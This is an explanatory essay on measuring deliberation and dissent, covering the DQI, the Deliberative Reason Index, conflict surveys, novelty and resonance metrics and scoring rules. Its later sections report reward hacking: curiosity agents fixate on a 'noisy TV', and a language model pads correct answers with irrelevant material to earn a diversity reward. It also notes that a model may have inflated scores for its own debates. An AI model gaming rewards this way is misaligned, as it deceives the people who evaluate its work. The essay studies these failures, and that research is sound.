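C-DQI = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₘ) / *m*

The first formula averages a category over the whole discussion, and the second averages the categories. Both give equal weight to everything they average, so one excellent objection barely changes the meeting's score, even if it changes the decision. In a meeting with seven segments and seven categories, an objection that raises one segment's justification score from 2 to 4 adds 2/49 to the meeting's score, or about 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

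Shizgal and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of 100 committee meetings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They tried six codebooks, one based on the original DQI and five that a language model had written or helped to write. To check validity, they compared the scores with a simpler measure. A separate model, GPT-6-luna, labelled every run of three consecutive turns as good or bad deliberation, and the share labelled good was the meeting's reference score.

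The rank correlations between the C-DQI and this reference ranged from 0.59 to 0.66. If both scores are normally distributed, they would rank two randomly chosen meetings in the same order a little more than seven times in ten. The C-DQI is therefore useful for finding patterns across hundreds of meetings but poor for judging a single one.

The reference score is a proxy produced by a language model, and people checked it only on easy cases. Pairs of annotators labelled 162 exchanges, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed. On 50 of the remaining exchanges, GPT-6-luna matched the human labels 82% of the time. The correlation therefore partly measures how much language models agree with each other about what good deliberation looks like.

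### Models agree about manners more than reasons

Agreement varied widely between categories, which the overall scores don't show. When six models applied the original DQI codebook to the Knesset transcripts, their Krippendorff's alpha for level of justification was 0.08, barely better than chance. With a codebook that a model wrote from academic papers on deliberation, alpha was 0.20 for justification and 0.79 for respect and civility.

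Shizgal and colleagues favor codebooks that a model wrote after reading some of the transcripts, because the six models agreed more when using them. Average alpha was 0.57 or 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the original DQI. These codebooks have no category for level of justification, which is the hardest for models to code. One of them has a category for procedural decorum, with an alpha of 0.83. The gain in reliability may come partly from leaving out level of justification. That can't be the whole explanation, since two of these codebooks also added emotional regulation, on which the models agreed very little.

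Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) reported the same pattern in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They gave copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions in groups of six. Three models scored 35 of the debates on some of the DQI's categories. GPT-6-sol rated the justification in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them an average of 1.95.

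GPT-6-sol may have inflated its own marks, but it scored only its own debates, so it could also be generous to any debate. The other two judges are also a shaky standard. They agreed fairly well about respect (weighted kappa 0.66) but much less about justification (0.27).

People did no better: when two of the researchers scored 105 turns from the debates, they agreed on justification at a kappa of 0.19. Their average scores were 1.36 and 2.39, a difference of about a third of the scale, even though they used the same rubric and had helped to design the study. Even the more generous of them gave lower marks than GPT-6-sol gave to the full set of debates, which is some evidence that the model's marks were too high.

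A more serious problem for the DQI is that Jang and colleagues got high scores without any discussion. In their "sealed monologue" condition, each agent saw only its own earlier turns. The monologues scored higher than the debates on justification (2.15 against 1.95) and at least as high on appeals to the common good and on respect.

In another condition, the researchers reminded agents of their positions at the start, and none changed sides during the debate. These groups scored 1.95 out of 2 on respect, while groups in which nearly half the agents changed sides scored 1.25. There's nothing wrong with keeping one's position, but a transcript in which everyone politely acknowledges everyone else can score very well even if nothing anyone said had an effect.

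### Whether reasons and preferences line up

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) scores a discussion using the participants' views rather than the transcript. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Before and after the discussion, each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranks a few possible policies. The index measures how closely participants' disagreement about the considerations matches their disagreement about the policies.

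For every pair of participants, the procedure calculates one correlation between their ratings of the statements and another between their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means opposite orders. The pair is consistent if the two correlations are equal. Two people who disagree completely about both the statements and the policies are perfectly consistent, so their disagreement can last without lowering the group's score.

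Take three members of the thermostat team. Ana worries most about overheating and wants to wait for a new relay. Ben worries most about missing the winter season and wants to launch now. Cleo has almost the same worries as Ana but initially wants to ship, as Ben does. To keep the numbers small, suppose that each of them orders four statements and four options as follows, where 1 means the strongest agreement or the most preferred option:

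| | Overheating is dangerous | Support can't cope | Later units passed their tests | We can't miss winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

| | Wait for a new relay | Wait a month | Ship to 200 homes | Launch now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo, before | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
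| Cleo, after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With four items, the rank correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. For example, Ana and Cleo differ by one place on two statements and agree on the others, so their correlation on considerations is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The gap is the difference between a pair's two correlations, ignoring its sign:

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences before | Gap before | Preferences after | Gap after |
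| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cleo | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.07 | −0.33 | 0.13 |

The team is as divided about the launch after the discussion as it was before, with an average correlation of −0.33 both times, though the two-to-one majority has switched from shipping to waiting. But the average gap has fallen from 1.07 to 0.13, because Cleo's preferences now match Cleo's worries. A count of heated replies or a measure of consensus would miss this improvement.

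Something similar happened in a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The jurors largely agreed about the considerations but not about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame political campaigning, which had polarised people around misleading claims from both sides. The group's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The index rose in 16 of 19 such forums, and the biggest influence on how much it rose was whether participants had spent time at the start building the group and its norms.

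### Two versions of the formula

To turn the gaps into an index, researchers have to choose a scale. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point on a graph and measure its distance from the line on which the two correlations are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, converts the average distance *d* into a score with

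DRI = (λ − 2*d*) / λ

where λ is the largest average distance that is theoretically possible. Two correlations can differ by at most 2, so the distance for a pair is at most √2. With λ = √2, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the average gap, which lies between −1 and 1. The thermostat team would go from −0.07 to 0.87.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives the range as −1 to 1 but prints a different formula, 1 minus *twice* the average gap, which can produce scores below −1. Two people who agree on every statement but rank the policies in opposite orders have a gap of 2, so they would score −3. The thermostat team would start at −1.13 and end at 0.73.

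Published scores probably use the doubled formula. Veri simulated random answers and reports average scores of about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. The doubled formula should give almost exactly these scores for Veri's design, while the undoubled one would give about 0.70 and 0.84. If published scores do use the doubled formula, a gain of 0.10 means that the average gap shrank by only 0.05.

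Veri's simulation also shows that meaningless answers can get respectable scores. When people answer at random, both correlations tend to be near zero and therefore near each other, which the index counts as consistency. Veri's scores rise with group size because the simulation compares two halves of a group. When the index compares pairs of people, as Niemeyer and colleagues do, the scores depend on the length of the survey instead. By the doubled formula, random answers would score about 0.1 on a survey with 30 statements and five policies, and about 0.4 on one with 40 statements and ten policies.

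It's therefore risky to compare DRI scores between topics with different surveys. Comparing the same group before and after a discussion is safer, since the survey stays the same. *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, Umbelino and Veri's manual for a free program that calculates the index, describes a test that repeatedly shuffles the data to see what score chance alone would produce.

Veri proposes giving less weight to pairs whose correlations are both below 0.2. The reported results look sensible, since random groups score close to zero and most real groups' scores hardly change. But the formula in the paper multiplies the *distance* by the weight, which would make random answers look even more consistent. The calculations presumably applied the weight to the consistency instead, so anyone who wants to use the correction should check the code first.

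### Consistent, but right?

The DRI is designed not to measure whether the group's conclusion is good. This makes it fair to unpopular opinions, but it also lets a group get a perfect score by being unanimous and wrong. If everybody on the thermostat team believed that overheating was harmless and wanted to launch, every pair would have two correlations of 1 and a gap of 0. A moderator who wanted a high DRI could get one by recruiting people who already thought alike.

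Cleo could also have closed the gap by rationalising. If Cleo had kept the original order of options but adopted Ben's order of statements, deciding that overheating wasn't dangerous after all, the average gap would again be 0.13. The score therefore doesn't distinguish changing one's preferences to fit the evidence from changing one's view of the evidence to fit one's preferences.

Researchers can partly separate the two by looking at which answers changed. Flechtner reports that in human assemblies, average agreement on preferences rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077, and takes this as a sign that people adjusted their preferences to considerations they shared. That is plausible, but averages like these could hide a lot of rationalising by individuals.

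The index also has an individual version, based on all the pairs that include a given person. It would be a bad way to identify good and bad contributors. Before the discussion, Cleo has by far the worst score on the team because Cleo combines Ana's worries with Ben's conclusion. Cleo was arguably confused, but people with an original idea often score badly too. Niemeyer and colleagues mention an environmentalist who surprises a group by supporting nuclear power because climate change is the greater risk. Until the others understand the argument, this person lowers the group's consistency and would score badly even if they were right.

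### Polite discussions that change little

Flechtner used AQuA and the DRI to compare groups of five language models with human groups. The study covered 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models held a discussion in 1,320 of the runs. In the other 660, they only answered the survey twice, which showed how much their answers varied without discussion.

| | Language models | People |
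| --- | --- | --- |
| Average AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |

The models scored nearly as well as people on AQuA, but discussion improved the consistency of their reasoning less than a third as much. That gain, 0.029, comes from discussions where the prompt spelled out norms of good deliberation. With a simpler prompt, Flechtner couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. The largest improvement, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge. On Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, discussion made reasoning less consistent.

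Flechtner's description of the transcripts fits these numbers. The models gave reasons, acknowledged each other and built elaborate policy proposals together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged how another model framed the question.

Lack of diversity may be part of the problem, since the models' views started out only a third as far apart as people's. Flechtner tested this in 60 further discussions by giving the models personas based on clusters of real survey answers. Their views then started further apart than those of the human groups, but the DRI still didn't rise.

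The table's comparison with people is rough, because the human AQuA figure comes from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative event, while the human DRI figure comes from the 12 assemblies. The confidence interval for the human gain (0.026 to 0.196) also overlaps with the one for the models (−0.004 to 0.076). The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But whatever the exact difference between models and people, the models' very polite discussions produced only small and unreliable gains in shared reasoning, so a high score for manners doesn't show that shared reasoning improved.

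### Asking the people involved

Organisational psychologists usually measure disagreement more simply, by asking team members about it. Karen Jehn's 1995 questionnaire separates task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between the people doing it. Members rate, for example, how often they disagree over ideas and how much personal tension there is, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers then average the answers across the team.

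This distinction is close to the one a conflict-reducing system needs, because a forum could try to reduce personal friction and leave arguments about the work alone. But the two tend to occur together. People may take criticism of their plan personally, and people who already dislike each other find more to criticise.

The evidence on performance has changed over time. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart found that teams with more conflict performed worse, whether the conflict was about the task or about relationships. The average correlation with performance was −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. Many researchers had expected task conflict to help.

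Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn repeated the exercise in 2012 with 116 studies and 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict again went with worse performance, but the strong negative correlation for task conflict had disappeared. Task conflict looked better when it was less closely tied to relationship conflict, when it occurred in top management teams, and when researchers measured decision quality or financial results. That fits the pilot-selection experiment, in which disagreement helped groups choose the right candidate. The results also suggest that a team doing routine work may gain little from arguing about it.

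These correlations don't prove that conflict caused the results. Poor performance may also cause conflict, since a failing team has more to argue about. The questionnaire also measures only how much people disagreed, not whether the disagreement was worth having. It counts an argument over a false rumour about a competitor as task conflict, just like an argument over the test data.

Averaging can also hide what happens to a dissenter. If four members of a team of five report no personal friction (1) and the fifth, whom the others have been excluding, reports the maximum (5), the team's average is 1.8, which looks fairly harmonious. Researchers who care about dissent should look at the spread of the answers as well as the average.

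### Crediting one dissenter

All of these measures can describe a discussion, and some can show that it went better than another. They can't say how much of the improvement a particular dissenter produced. If *Q* is the quality of a discussion by whichever measure, Ana's contribution is

*Q*(with Ana) − *Q*(without Ana)

and the team only ever observes the first term. With numerical forecasts, anyone can recompute the group's average without one member, but nobody can recompute a conversation.

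Deleting Ana's messages from the transcript and scoring the rest doesn't work, because the other messages are partly replies to hers. If Ana's warning led Ben to look up the test results, his message would stay in the transcript and he would get the credit. This method would also miss most of the benefit in cases like the pilot-selection experiment, where a lone dissenter got the whole group talking more.

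Removing Ana's survey answers from the DRI has the same fault. After the discussion, the gap between Ben and Cleo is 0.2 whether or not the calculation includes Ana. But suppose Ana changed Cleo's mind. If Ana had missed the meeting, Cleo would still have wanted to ship, and the gap would have been 1.6. Ana's effect on the rest of the team was then to narrow the gap by 1.4, and no calculation on surveys from a meeting Ana attended can reveal that.

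The reliable solution is an experiment that randomly assigns dissenters to some groups and not to others. A simple comparison needs around 175 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size that Li and colleagues found for their chatbot. Even then, the experiment would estimate only the average effect of having a dissenter. That could justify a policy of inviting one, but it couldn't show that Ana deserved a bonus for last Tuesday's discussion.

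Jang and colleagues' results suggest that using language models to simulate the missing discussion, with the models playing the team once with Ana and once without, would badly underestimate dissenters. Their agents often changed their minds during debates, but in five of six models the groups ended up in nearly the same place, on average, when the agents couldn't hear each other. Hearing other agents affected individual groups only slightly. If the agents would have changed their minds anyway, removing one of them will appear to make almost no difference.

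Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real event, a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Among people who took a side, support for finishing them went from 59.3% to 59.2% during the final three-day session. In the simulations it moved by as much as 18 percentage points, and all six models ended with a majority against. Simulations this inaccurate are a poor guide to how a discussion that never took place would have gone.

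For a single meeting, the most practical option may be to ask the others what changed their minds. Cleo might say it was the nine overheated units in the log. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, and some would rather not credit a colleague they find annoying. But Cleo's answer is specific enough for the team to check who first mentioned the log and whether anyone else was likely to open it.

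## Novelty relative to the group

A person can easily check who first mentioned the test log in one meeting, but checking a forum with thousands of messages takes a program. The usual method measures novelty, or how far a contribution departs from what the group has said before. Some researchers also measure whether later contributions resemble it. Neither calculation needs human labels, so both avoid the problem of judges who all belong to the prevailing side.

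### Surprise in bits

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, start with a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mix of these topics. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the shares of *k* topics in a message, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are their shares in another message, the surprise of the first relative to the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

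KL(*s* | *p*) = *s*₁ log₂(*s*₁ / *p*₁) + … + *s*ₖ log₂(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The result is in bits. It's zero if the two mixes are the same, and it grows quickly when a message concentrates on topics that were rare before. A message's *novelty* is its average surprise relative to each of the *n* messages before it. Its *transience* is its average surprise relative to each of the *n* messages after it, so transience is high if the later talk doesn't resemble the message. Resonance is the difference between them:

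resonance = novelty − transience

Suppose the thermostat team's messages have only three topics: the launch schedule, safety, and everything else. So far every message has had the mix (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Somebody then posts a reasoned objection that is mostly about safety, with the mix (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Its novelty is

0.2 log₂(0.2/0.7) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) = −0.361 + 1.265 + 0 = 0.904

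or about 0.90 bits. A message of gibberish, which the topic model assigns almost entirely to "everything else", has the mix (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and a novelty of 2.56 bits. A program that ranked messages by novelty would therefore put the gibberish far above the objection. Changing the formula doesn't necessarily help. *Context is Key(NMF)* (2024), a study of Chinese diaspora media, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that can't exceed 1 bit. The gibberish still scores higher on that measure, by 0.54 to 0.21.

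Resonance depends on where the talk goes next:

| Message | Topic mix of later messages | Novelty | Transience | Resonance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objection that the team takes up | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Gibberish | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2.56 | 2.54 | 0.03 |
| Provocation that starts a quarrel | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.56 | 0.05 | 2.51 |
| Objection that the team ignores | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
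| Objection just before the quarrel | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.90 | 1.87 | −0.96 |

(The resonance column uses unrounded figures.)

The gibberish scores almost nothing because nobody takes it up. The provocation, "This team couldn't ship a brick", has the same topic mix as the gibberish in this example, but it scores highest if everybody starts arguing about who is incompetent, with more than three times the resonance of the objection. The formula doesn't account for whether the new topic was worth discussing.

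A warning that the team ignores scores zero, however accurate it is. If the team follows a troll's provocation instead, the warning gets a negative score, because the troll has moved the discussion even further from safety.

Topic mixes also don't record which side a message takes. "The units overheat" and "the units don't overheat" use nearly the same words, so they have nearly the same mix. Someone who objects to the schedule in the vocabulary the team already uses will score near zero on novelty, even if nobody has objected before. A message can also score high on resonance by coincidence. If a competitor recalls a similar product, everyone will start discussing overheating, and a message that happened to mention it just before the news will score high.

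### A revolutionary parliament

Barron and colleagues applied these formulas, with 100 topics, to 44,913 speeches from the National Constituent Assembly (1789–1791), the first parliament of the French Revolution. Speeches with high novelty usually had high transience too, so most new patterns soon faded. But resonance tended to rise with novelty, for windows from one speech up to about 100, or roughly a day of debate. Barron and colleagues call this an innovation bias, meaning the assembly took up new patterns of speech more readily than would be expected if it had no preference for them. Their scores for individual speakers imply that, with a window of 36 speeches, resonance rose by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of novelty.

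This slope could be misleading, because novelty is part of the definition of resonance. A speech that is very unlike the previous 36 will usually be a bit less unlike the next 36, just as very tall parents tend to have somewhat shorter children. If novelty and transience had the same spread and a correlation of 0.82, an assembly with no preference for new ideas would also produce a slope of 0.3. Running the transcript backwards would test for this, because it swaps novelty and transience. A similar slope in both directions would suggest that the group doesn't favor new ideas.

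Comparisons between speakers are safer, since they can measure each speaker against the overall trend. These figures are in standard deviations:

| Speaker | Novelty | Resonance | Resonance compared with the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximilien Robespierre, radical | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.14 |
| Jean-Sifrein Maury, conservative priest | −0.46 | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| Théodore Vernier, tax specialist | +0.55 | −0.14 | −0.31 |

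Robespierre introduced new patterns that other speakers copied, while Maury kept to the existing patterns and got others to do the same. Maury opposed much of what the Revolution was doing, so he is arguably the clearest dissenter of the three. Yet his novelty is well below average, as is that of the right wing as a whole (−0.32). A forum that rewarded novelty would have favored the radicals over the people who objected to them.

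Barron and colleagues suggest that speakers like Vernier, whose resonance was low, either had little lasting influence or settled questions so conclusively that the assembly moved on. The assembly's committees provide some evidence that the second can happen. From late 1790, the assembly increasingly accepted committee proposals with little discussion. A sample of proposals that passed without debate had an average novelty of 1.57 and a resonance of 0.14, well below the 0.47 or so that the trend would predict for that novelty.

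This is a serious problem for anyone using resonance to find valuable dissent, because the best response to a warning is often short. If somebody posts the overheating data, the manager replies "Launch is off", and the team moves on to another topic, the warning has changed the decision but will have low resonance. High resonance isn't a sign of merit either. Robespierre later led the Committee of Public Safety, which executed thousands of people, including many of the speakers whom Barron and colleagues scored.

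### Distance between meanings

Topic models need a fair amount of text, and a forum message may have only ten words. An alternative is to use embeddings. A language model assigns each text a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A simple novelty score is 1 minus a message's average cosine similarity to the group's other messages.

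The average has a flaw, which is that people can score well by repeating a point that is rare in the group. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, use a formula that also looks for duplicates:

*u* = 1 − (*a* + *m*) / 2

Here *a* is a text's average similarity to the others in its group and *m* is its similarity to the closest match. The formula was designed for comparing a language model's answers, but it would work for messages too. Suppose an objection has an average similarity of 0.4 to the team's other messages and the closest match is 0.5. Its novelty is then 0.55. If somebody has already made the same point and the closest match is 0.9, its novelty falls to 0.35. The courteous questioner who keeps asking for a definition of "ready" would soon get low scores, but unfortunately so would an engineer who repeats a warning because nobody answered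 it.

Average distance is also a poor measure of a whole group's variety. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model trained only for quality recommended Tokyo in 97 of 100 answers about which city to visit. When training also rewarded the average distance between pairs of answers, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100, because a few widely separated clusters are enough for a high average. The researchers preferred to reward the volume that the answers' embeddings span, which is close to zero if the answers form tight clusters, and this produced 11 different cities. A forum that scored itself by average distance could likewise score well with two hostile camps repeating their slogans.

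Another approach is to measure how surprising a message's words are to a language model that has read the discussion so far, but gibberish also scores very high on this measure. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) subtracts how surprising the same words would be without any context, so unusual wording alone doesn't raise the score. Gibberish then scores near zero, because it is about equally surprising with and without context. But a relevant objection usually gets a negative score, because the earlier discussion makes its words easier to predict, so the remark about the coffee machine would again rank above the overheating data.

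Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, compared several of these measures with people's ratings of how much each remark in a debate or community meeting advanced the group's understanding. The ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the number of new words, 0.68 with the total surprise to a language model, and 0.70 with length alone. The ratings also depended on relevance, which none of these three measures accounts for.

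### Compared with what, and for how long

A novelty score can change greatly with the reference group. Park, Nam and Park (2019), in *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts*, scored 900 piano works by 19 composers by how improbable their note combinations were, given earlier works. They compared each piece with all earlier pieces in the data, and separately with earlier pieces by the same composer. The two scores were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.82). Muzio Clementi was the main exception, because his pieces were novel compared with his own earlier work but conventional compared with that of other composers.

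The novelty of valued dissent depends on what the particular group already knows. A point that every safety engineer has heard can still be new to a launch team. But a program usually has only the transcript, so if the team has been discussing overheating on the phone, the first written message about it will look new.

The first few comments in a thread also have an advantage, because there is little before them to compare them with. Park and colleagues have little confidence in the high novelty of their Baroque composers for the same reason, as their data contained little earlier music. They also doubt that novelty alone is a sign of value. If it were, anyone could produce a masterpiece by assembling elements that nobody had used before. Beethoven ranked in the lower half of their composers for novelty.

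The length of the window matters just as much. Suppose the team ignores the safety objection for ten messages and then follows it up for thirty messages with the mix (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The objection's resonance is 0 with a window of 10 messages and 0.57 with a window of 40. Barron and colleagues tried windows of up to 5,000 speeches, or about three months. Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, used 12 months for a collection of research papers, while *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* calculates transience from the next turn alone. A short window tends to miss objections that people need time to accept, which may well be the ones that challenge the group most. A long window picks them up but also gives other events more time to change the subject.

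Embedding distances also depend on passage length. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, studied 27 stories that museum visitors wrote in turns with a language model. The distance between passages shrank as the passages got longer, because the average of a long passage is closer to the average of the whole story. A distance of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the passages were.

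Fundal and colleagues also calculated novelty and resonance from a language model's surprise. Resonance rose with novelty at a slope of 0.97 for people and 0.84 for the AI. They interpret this as showing that surprising turns tend to persist, especially human ones, but the arithmetic gives a more mundane explanation. The slope equals 1 minus the rate at which transience rises with novelty, so it would be exactly 1 if novelty and transience were unrelated. A slope of 0.97 means that knowing how surprising a visitor's turn was would barely help to predict its transience.

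### The noisy TV

Researchers who train artificial agents have the same trouble with gibberish. An agent in a maze may wander for a long time before it finds anything useful, so programmers often add a reward for curiosity. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets a reward equal to its prediction error. This leads it to unfamiliar places, where its predictions are bad. But if the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent's predictions never improve and it keeps getting the reward, so it may stay in front of the screen. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

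*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea by putting a television in a simulated maze that changed to a random channel when the agent took a certain action. The agents learned much more slowly, though with enough training some learned to reach the goal consistently.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain the failure as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. An agent can reduce its uncertainty about an unexplored corridor by looking at it, but no amount of looking will help it predict static. The usual remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error after the model has learned from what it saw. If *e* is the error, the two rewards are

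surprise reward = *e* before learning

progress reward = *e* before learning − *e* after learning

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace both ideas to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. They compared them in a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed the agent a pattern of 200 binary pixels. In half of the cells, the pattern was always the same. In the other half, it changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed patterns:

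| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
| --- | --- |
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Surprise minus an estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |

Predicting medium grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought surprise had learned essentially nothing about the fixed patterns. Rewarding progress helped a lot, but the agent still did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang blame the difficulty of judging progress from a single observation. Learning from one random picture also makes the model slightly better at predicting that same picture, so static can still produce a small reward. Their method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain however long the agent looks, and subtracts that estimate from the surprise.

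A method that protects against noise can explore less than other methods when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues tested a version of the progress reward in a simulation of a car on a hill. When the agent could produce random observations, it explored 67% of the possible situations, more than with any of six other methods. Without the noise, it explored 77%, while the best of the other methods reached 91%.

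### From static to discussion

A forum could similarly reward messages that improve the group's understanding, whether or not they surprise anyone. Gibberish and remarks about the coffee machine would earn nothing, because they don't help anyone understand the launch. Improving the group's understanding is close to the definition of valued dissent, and scores for useful new information are meant to measure something similar. But the remedy depends on conditions that hold in a maze and often don't hold in a discussion.

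An agent in a maze finds out immediately whether its prediction was right, but the thermostat team may not learn whether the product is dangerous until months after the launch. A program could get faster feedback by predicting the next messages instead. But a troll with a running joke becomes predictable after a few repetitions, and so does a liar who sticks to one story, so the program would be rewarded for learning to predict them even if nobody learned more about thermostats.

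The reward also depends on the learner's ability. Bhaskara and Wang point out that their estimate of unavoidable error includes anything the particular model can't learn. That makes sense for an agent with limited capacity, which shouldn't waste time on patterns it will never master. In a group, though, an objection that nobody present can follow would count as noise, and a correct warning to a team that refuses to listen would earn no reward.

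Another difference is that people who want attention adapt to their audience, while a television doesn't. Training language models with novelty rewards gives some idea of what happens when whoever produces the novelty is also rewarded for it. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, who ran the test with the cities, a model was rewarded for correct final answers to arithmetic problems and for varied responses. It learned to answer correctly and then add random material. For example, after solving a problem about gold and silver coins, it went on to an unrelated question about powers of 5.

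The researchers then reduced the diversity reward for responses that had little to do with the question. But the model answered a question about how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, then made up another question about how long he walks his dog. The problem disappeared only when the researchers used a separate model to judge the quality of the whole response. People on a forum could easily do the same thing by adding a paragraph of loosely related material to a safe comment.

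*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps its diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions, because on hard problems a model can earn a reward for diversity much more easily than one for being correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct solutions, and it measures their novelty against a frozen copy of the model. If the reference kept changing, the target would drift towards whatever the model was already doing well. A frozen reference would suit a discussion less well, because an objection that was new in January would still count as new in June, after 50 people had made it.

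Rewarding only correct solutions works in mathematics because there is an answer key, which a team arguing about a launch doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues use a majority vote instead. Their model answers each question several times, and a valid answer gets a reward between 0.5 and 1 if it agrees with the majority and between −1 and −0.5 if it doesn't. Novelty determines only where the reward falls within that range. After training on one set of problems, the model solved 43.2% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it had 16 attempts at each, compared with 27.0% without the novelty reward.

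It would be a bad rule for a forum, though. If nine of ten answers make the same mistake and the tenth is right, the right answer gets at most −0.5 and each wrong one gets at least 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found that their method preserved correct minority answers better than rewarding agreement alone, but it does this by penalising unusual minority answers a little less. A forum that copied it would mostly reward people for finding new arguments for what the group already believes.

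## Information the group would otherwise lack

Many of the thermostat team's arguments are about whether something will happen. If each member gives a probability that some units will overheat in the first month, anyone can check the forecasts later. A forum or company can then credit a minority view for the information it added rather than for being unusual.

That only works if people say what they really think. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which people get the best expected score by reporting their true probability. The quadratic score is a common one. On a scale from 0 to 100, a forecast of probability *r* scores

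100 − 100(1 − *r*)² if the event happens, and 100 − 100*r*² if it doesn't.

Suppose an engineer believes that there's a 70% chance of overheating:

| Reported probability | Score if units overheat | Score if they don't | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Honesty gives the best expected score. Reporting a probability that differs from one's belief by *d*, in either direction, lowers the expected score by 100*d*² points. Squaring the error matters because if the rule subtracted the unsquared error instead, the engineer would expect 58 points for an honest 70% and 70 points for claiming to be certain.

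### Scoring the group without one member

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, use the quadratic score to measure what each person adds to a group. They average everyone's forecasts and score the average, then take out one person's forecasts and score it again. If *S*ᵢ is the group's score on event *i* and *T*ᵢ is its score without a particular member, that member's contribution over *n* events is

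*C* = [(*S*₁ − *T*₁) + … + (*S*ₙ − *T*ₙ)] / *n*

Nobody could make this comparison for Ana's part in a conversation, but it works for forecasts as long as people make them independently.

Someone who is less accurate than everyone else can still make the group more accurate. Suppose the launch will bring 900 support requests. Ana, Ben and Cleo guess 600, 620 and 640, so their average of 620 is 280 too low. A fourth member, Dan, guesses 1,260, which is off by 360, more than any of the others. But including his guess raises the average to 780, which is 120 too low.

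Errors can't offset each other like this on a single yes-or-no event, because if the event happens, nobody's probability can be too high. They can over several events. Here are two that both happen:

| | Units overheat | Support is overwhelmed | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben and Cleo (each) | 30% | 90% | 75.0 |
| Dan | 80% | 20% | 66.0 |
| Group without Dan | 30% | 90% | 75.0 |
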